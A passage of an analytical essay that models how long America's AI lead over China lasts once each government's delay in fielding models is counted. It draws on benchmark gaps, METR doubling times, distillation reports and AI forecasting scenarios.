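AI meant to improve security faces the same obstacle. A White House budget official said outdated compliance rules were still slowing the use of AI to defend government networks, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Says Compliance Still Slows AI Cyber Deployment*. Carroll proposes agents that would collect earlier security reviews from across the government for officials to reuse. But a collection of every system's weaknesses would be very valuable to a spy, so Carroll wants to try the agents on low-risk, unclassified systems first and never use them for nuclear command. The most sensitive systems would therefore benefit last, if at all.

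## How much of a lead is left after the delay?

The Cipher Brief argues that America's lead in AI models is worth little to its military. Chinese open models are three to six months behind the best American ones, or about seven months on a broader estimate, while armed forces take years to turn AI into an advantage in battle. The Cipher Brief therefore calls a lead of this size "effectively meaningless".

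But China's armed forces need time too. If both countries take three years to put a model to use, and the American lab had it seven months earlier, the American military will also be using it seven months earlier. A long delay postpones that advantage but doesn't remove it unless China is at least seven months quicker at putting models to use. The Cipher Brief says China is quicker, and it quotes Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, who says a three-month gap can disappear if the other side is better at turning AI into "operational tempo". That may be right, but judging it requires knowing how long both countries take, and not only the United States.

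### The fielded lead

Suppose an American lab has a new capability in month 0. The US government starts using it once its own conversion lag has passed. A Chinese lab reaches the same capability later, after a time equal to the capability lead, and China's government starts using it after a further lag of its own. The fielded lead is the time between the two governments' starting dates:

fielded lead = capability lead + rival's conversion lag − own conversion lag

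If US labs are seven months ahead of China's, the United States keeps the full seven-month lead when both countries take equally long to put a model to use. If the United States takes nine months and China four, the United States starts using the model in month 9 and China starts using its equivalent in month 11, so the lead shrinks to two months. If the United States takes 18 months and China four, China starts in month 11, seven months before the United States, even though its labs matched the model seven months late.

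The start date doesn't affect how much of the lead is left, as long as both countries' dates count from the same point. Labs often use a model internally for months before they release it. Counting from the internal date adds those months to both the capability lead and the US lag, so the extra months cancel out.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The seven-month figure comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. Between 2023 and December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In spring 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind.

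In July the Chinese lab Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat most American models in several rankings. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that US leaders had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

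The most careful public estimate since Kimi K3's release comes from the blogger scaling01 (2026), whose *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* shows that the size of the US lead depends heavily on the test. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on an index weighted towards coding and agent tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's broader index. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* gives slightly different scores on Epoch's index, 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gap is a little over four months of progress. Both estimates use the same index, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

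These figures measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. The lead in the formula is instead how long Chinese models will take to match the best current American model. That time is longer than the backward-looking gap if the leader is pulling away, and it is less certain because it is a forecast. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot and its Chinese rival Z.AI would each need almost nine months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, counting from its restricted launch in April 2026. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave 11 months.

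Recent news suggests the gap may grow. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but was behind schedule. One cause was better American safeguards against *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. If the model then matched Mythos Preview, Z.AI would have taken about nine to 12 months to catch up. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026) estimates in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could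 reach nine months.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to a record low of about 3%. That is a difference in scores, so using it in the formula requires an estimate of how many months of progress 3% represents.

Nine months therefore seems a reasonable central estimate of the capability lead, and five months a low one. The table shows the three cases recalculated. A negative number means that China uses the capability first.

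| US lag and China's lag | Lead of 5 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 9 and 4 months | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 18 and 4 months | −9 | −7 | −5 |

Estimates of the model gap range from five to nine months, which changes each result by only four months. Changing the US lag from nine months to 18 changes each result by nine months. A better estimate of the two lags would therefore help more than a better estimate of the model gap, though far fewer people try to measure the lags.

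Lags found in public records could either shrink or extend a US lead. China's army was reportedly using DeepSeek's models for non-combat work about two months after R1 came out, while GPT-5.4 took about six months to reach GenAI.mil. With those lags, a nine-month US capability lead would shrink to five months. But Gemini 3.5 Flash reached GenAI.mil on the day of its release. With no US lag and the same two-month lag for China, the lead would grow to 11 months. These are lags to first use or availability, mostly for office work, so they don't show who would be ahead in regular use or on secret networks.

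### When equal delays still hurt

Equal delays cancel out in the formula however long they are. That assumes nothing important happens while both governments wait.

If a war starts after one year, for example, and both governments need two years to field the capability, neither has it by then, and the lab's lead has no effect on the fighting. If both need only three months, the United States has the capability from month 3 and China, whose labs are nine months behind, from month 12. The fielded lead is nine months in both cases, but the United States gets to use it only if the delay is short.

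A rival can also protect itself before the other side is ready. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in software that a Chinese ministry uses. A US agency needs nine months to put the model to work, but after six months somebody else finds the same flaw with a public model and the ministry installs the fix. The agency can no longer use that flaw to break in, even if China's own hackers are years away from using a similar model.

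Copying shortens the capability lead itself. SCSP cites Anthropic's allegation that four Chinese companies collected at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax, one of the four, reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found that the copying methods were becoming more sophisticated.

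Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that a rival can distil a commercial model before the US military has finished building that model into its systems, so the advantage "evaporates". Like The Cipher Brief's argument, this overlooks the time the rival's military needs to build the copy into its own systems. If distillation cut the capability lead from nine months to three, and both militaries took equally long to build the models in, the US would still have a three-month lead. That is a serious loss, but the lead would disappear only if the rival's military also took less time than the US military.

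Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place staff inside the labs to spot important new capabilities, then negotiate a period of exclusive use before public release. The government would pay the lab for lost revenue. If a rival can't start copying the model until its release, each month of exclusive use adds a month to the fielded lead. The current voluntary arrangement allows up to 30 days, so it could add one month at most, and only for an office ready to use the model immediately. A longer period would help more, but American companies would also have to wait, including those that need the model to find flaws in their own software.

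The capability lead also depends on what American labs do. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the abilities that Chinese labs develop with their own chips, talent and data from those they get from the United States, for example through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If American labs released less or guarded their work better, Chinese progress would probably slow. The nine-month estimate therefore assumes current policies and could change if they do.

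### How far is the state behind its own labs?

A government can be ahead of every rival and still be using much weaker AI than its own country's labs have. If capability doubles every *d* months and the government's lag is *L* months, the labs' capability has doubled *L*/*d* times since they first had the model the government is using, so the government is behind by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With a doubling time of four months, a lag of three months gives a factor of about 1.7, nine months gives 4.8 and 18 months gives 23.

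Four months is close to the best available measurement, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. METR (2026) found in its January update that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and about every 196 days since 2019.

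Suppose a lab's newest model has a time horizon of 16 hours. If time horizons double every 131 days, an office nine months behind has a model with a time horizon of just under four hours. The difference may not matter for a memo that takes a person an hour, but it matters a lot for a two-day job such as tracing a fault through a large program.

The doubling time is uncertain. By October 2026 the estimate was about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Across that interval alone, an 18-month lag could leave a government behind by a factor of 11 to 39. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The newest models are even harder to assess, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research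 are becoming harder to measure.

The size of the gap also depends on the scale used. The best models gain about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so a nine-month lag puts an office 10.5 points behind and an 18-month lag puts it 21 points behind. The nine-month gap is somewhat larger than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts at about eight points. Doubling the lag doubles the gap on this index, but it squares the factor on METR's scale. Neither scale measures how much more work an office would get done with the newer model.

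### What if progress speeds up?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The assessment drew on interviews and on internal data, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the comparison period is March 2024 to October 2025, and the uncertainty range is roughly 1.3 to three times the earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other labs.

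METR didn't measure this acceleration in time horizons, so applying it to the doubling time is an assumption. The last column below shows the result if the doubling time halved from 131 days.

| Government's lag | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 65.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 9 months | 2.6 | 4.3 | 18 |
| 18 months | 6.9 | 18 | 330 |

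Halving the doubling time squares the factor, so faster progress hurts slow offices far more than quick ones. An office with a nine-month lag would then have to cut it to four and a half months to stay where it was relative to the labs. Nobody has tested whether the trend holds that far, so the figure of 330 is best read as a sign that the two models would hardly be comparable.

These factors depend on when the lag starts. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, although it may not have been the same version the company launched on 7 April. The public got Fable 5, a closely related model, in June, about 105 days after staff got Mythos Preview. At 131 days per doubling, that wait multiplies the gap by about 1.7. An office that takes nine months from public release is therefore behind by a factor of 7.4 counted from staff access, instead of 4.3 counted from public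 release. A Pentagon office that met its 30-day target would still be about four and a half months behind the lab.

The NSA, which had Mythos before the public did, was reportedly using it within eight weeks of Anthropic's own staff.

### A fast forecast and a slow one

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its forecasts forward sharply because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless the labs deliberately slow down. They mean AI so capable that a lab would rather lose all its human researchers than work with the best humans and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

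The same group's February estimate gives a slower scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress with their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they raised the figure to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put full automation of coding around mid-2028, in line with this slower path.

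The table adds the government's lag to two dates when a lab might first have AI that beats top experts, the end of 2027 and mid-2029.

| Government's lag | Lab has it at the end of 2027 | Lab has it in mid-2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| 9 months | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 18 months | Mid-2029 | End of 2030 |

In the fast scenario, an office with an 18-month lag would be using a model from about the time of Fable 5 at the end of 2027. If the office started an 18-month project in December 2026 to connect its records and train its staff, it would finish in mid-2028. That is about six months too late in the fast scenario and a year early in the slow one. The table assumes that the lag stays the same, although AI that good would probably do some of the adoption work.

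These dates are best treated as scenarios, because the forecasts can change quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. At the time, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implies.

Faster progress could also change the lead over China. Suppose both countries' labs gain 14 index points a year and the American labs are eight points, or about seven months, ahead. If the American pace doubles for six months and the Chinese pace doesn't change, the gap grows to 15 points, which Chinese labs would need 13 months to cover at their old pace. But Lifland and colleagues warn that if a lab trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the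 weights. After a theft, the capability lead would shrink to the time it took to steal the files and get them running. The fielded lead would then depend almost entirely on which government put the model to use faster.

### One country, many leads

A government's lag is different for each kind of work, though the formula gives only one number. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the US military already uses AI for intelligence and planning, but that using it at the tactical level is harder. The Army's program for AI that works without a good connection is still at an early stage.

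The capability lead also varies by task. Kimi K3 looked close to the best American models at coding, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got to between steps 28 and 29. When tested on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never took full control, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. The gap has been narrowing, though. According to The Decoder, UK AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

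The US lead in AI that governments are using may be longest in hacking, where US models are well ahead and the NSA starts using them within weeks. The United States may have no such lead in office work, where a slightly weaker model is good enough and the government that adopts models faster is ahead.

Government offices also adopt a new capability at different times, so no single date marks when a government puts it to use. Suppose a tenth of US offices use a new model by month 2 and half by month 20. China's labs catch up in month 9, and a tenth of Chinese offices use the labs' version by month 12 and half by month 17. The United States reaches a tenth of its offices ten months before China does, but reaches half three months after. The ten-month lead matters more for work that a few specialists can do, and the three-month lag matters more for logistics or maintenance.

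The formula also leaves out how many copies of a model a government can run. Elbaum writes that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15%. If both countries had equally good models and used all their computing power to run them, the United States could run roughly five times as many copies. But most of the US chips are in commercial data centres, and the Pentagon is short of them on its own networks.
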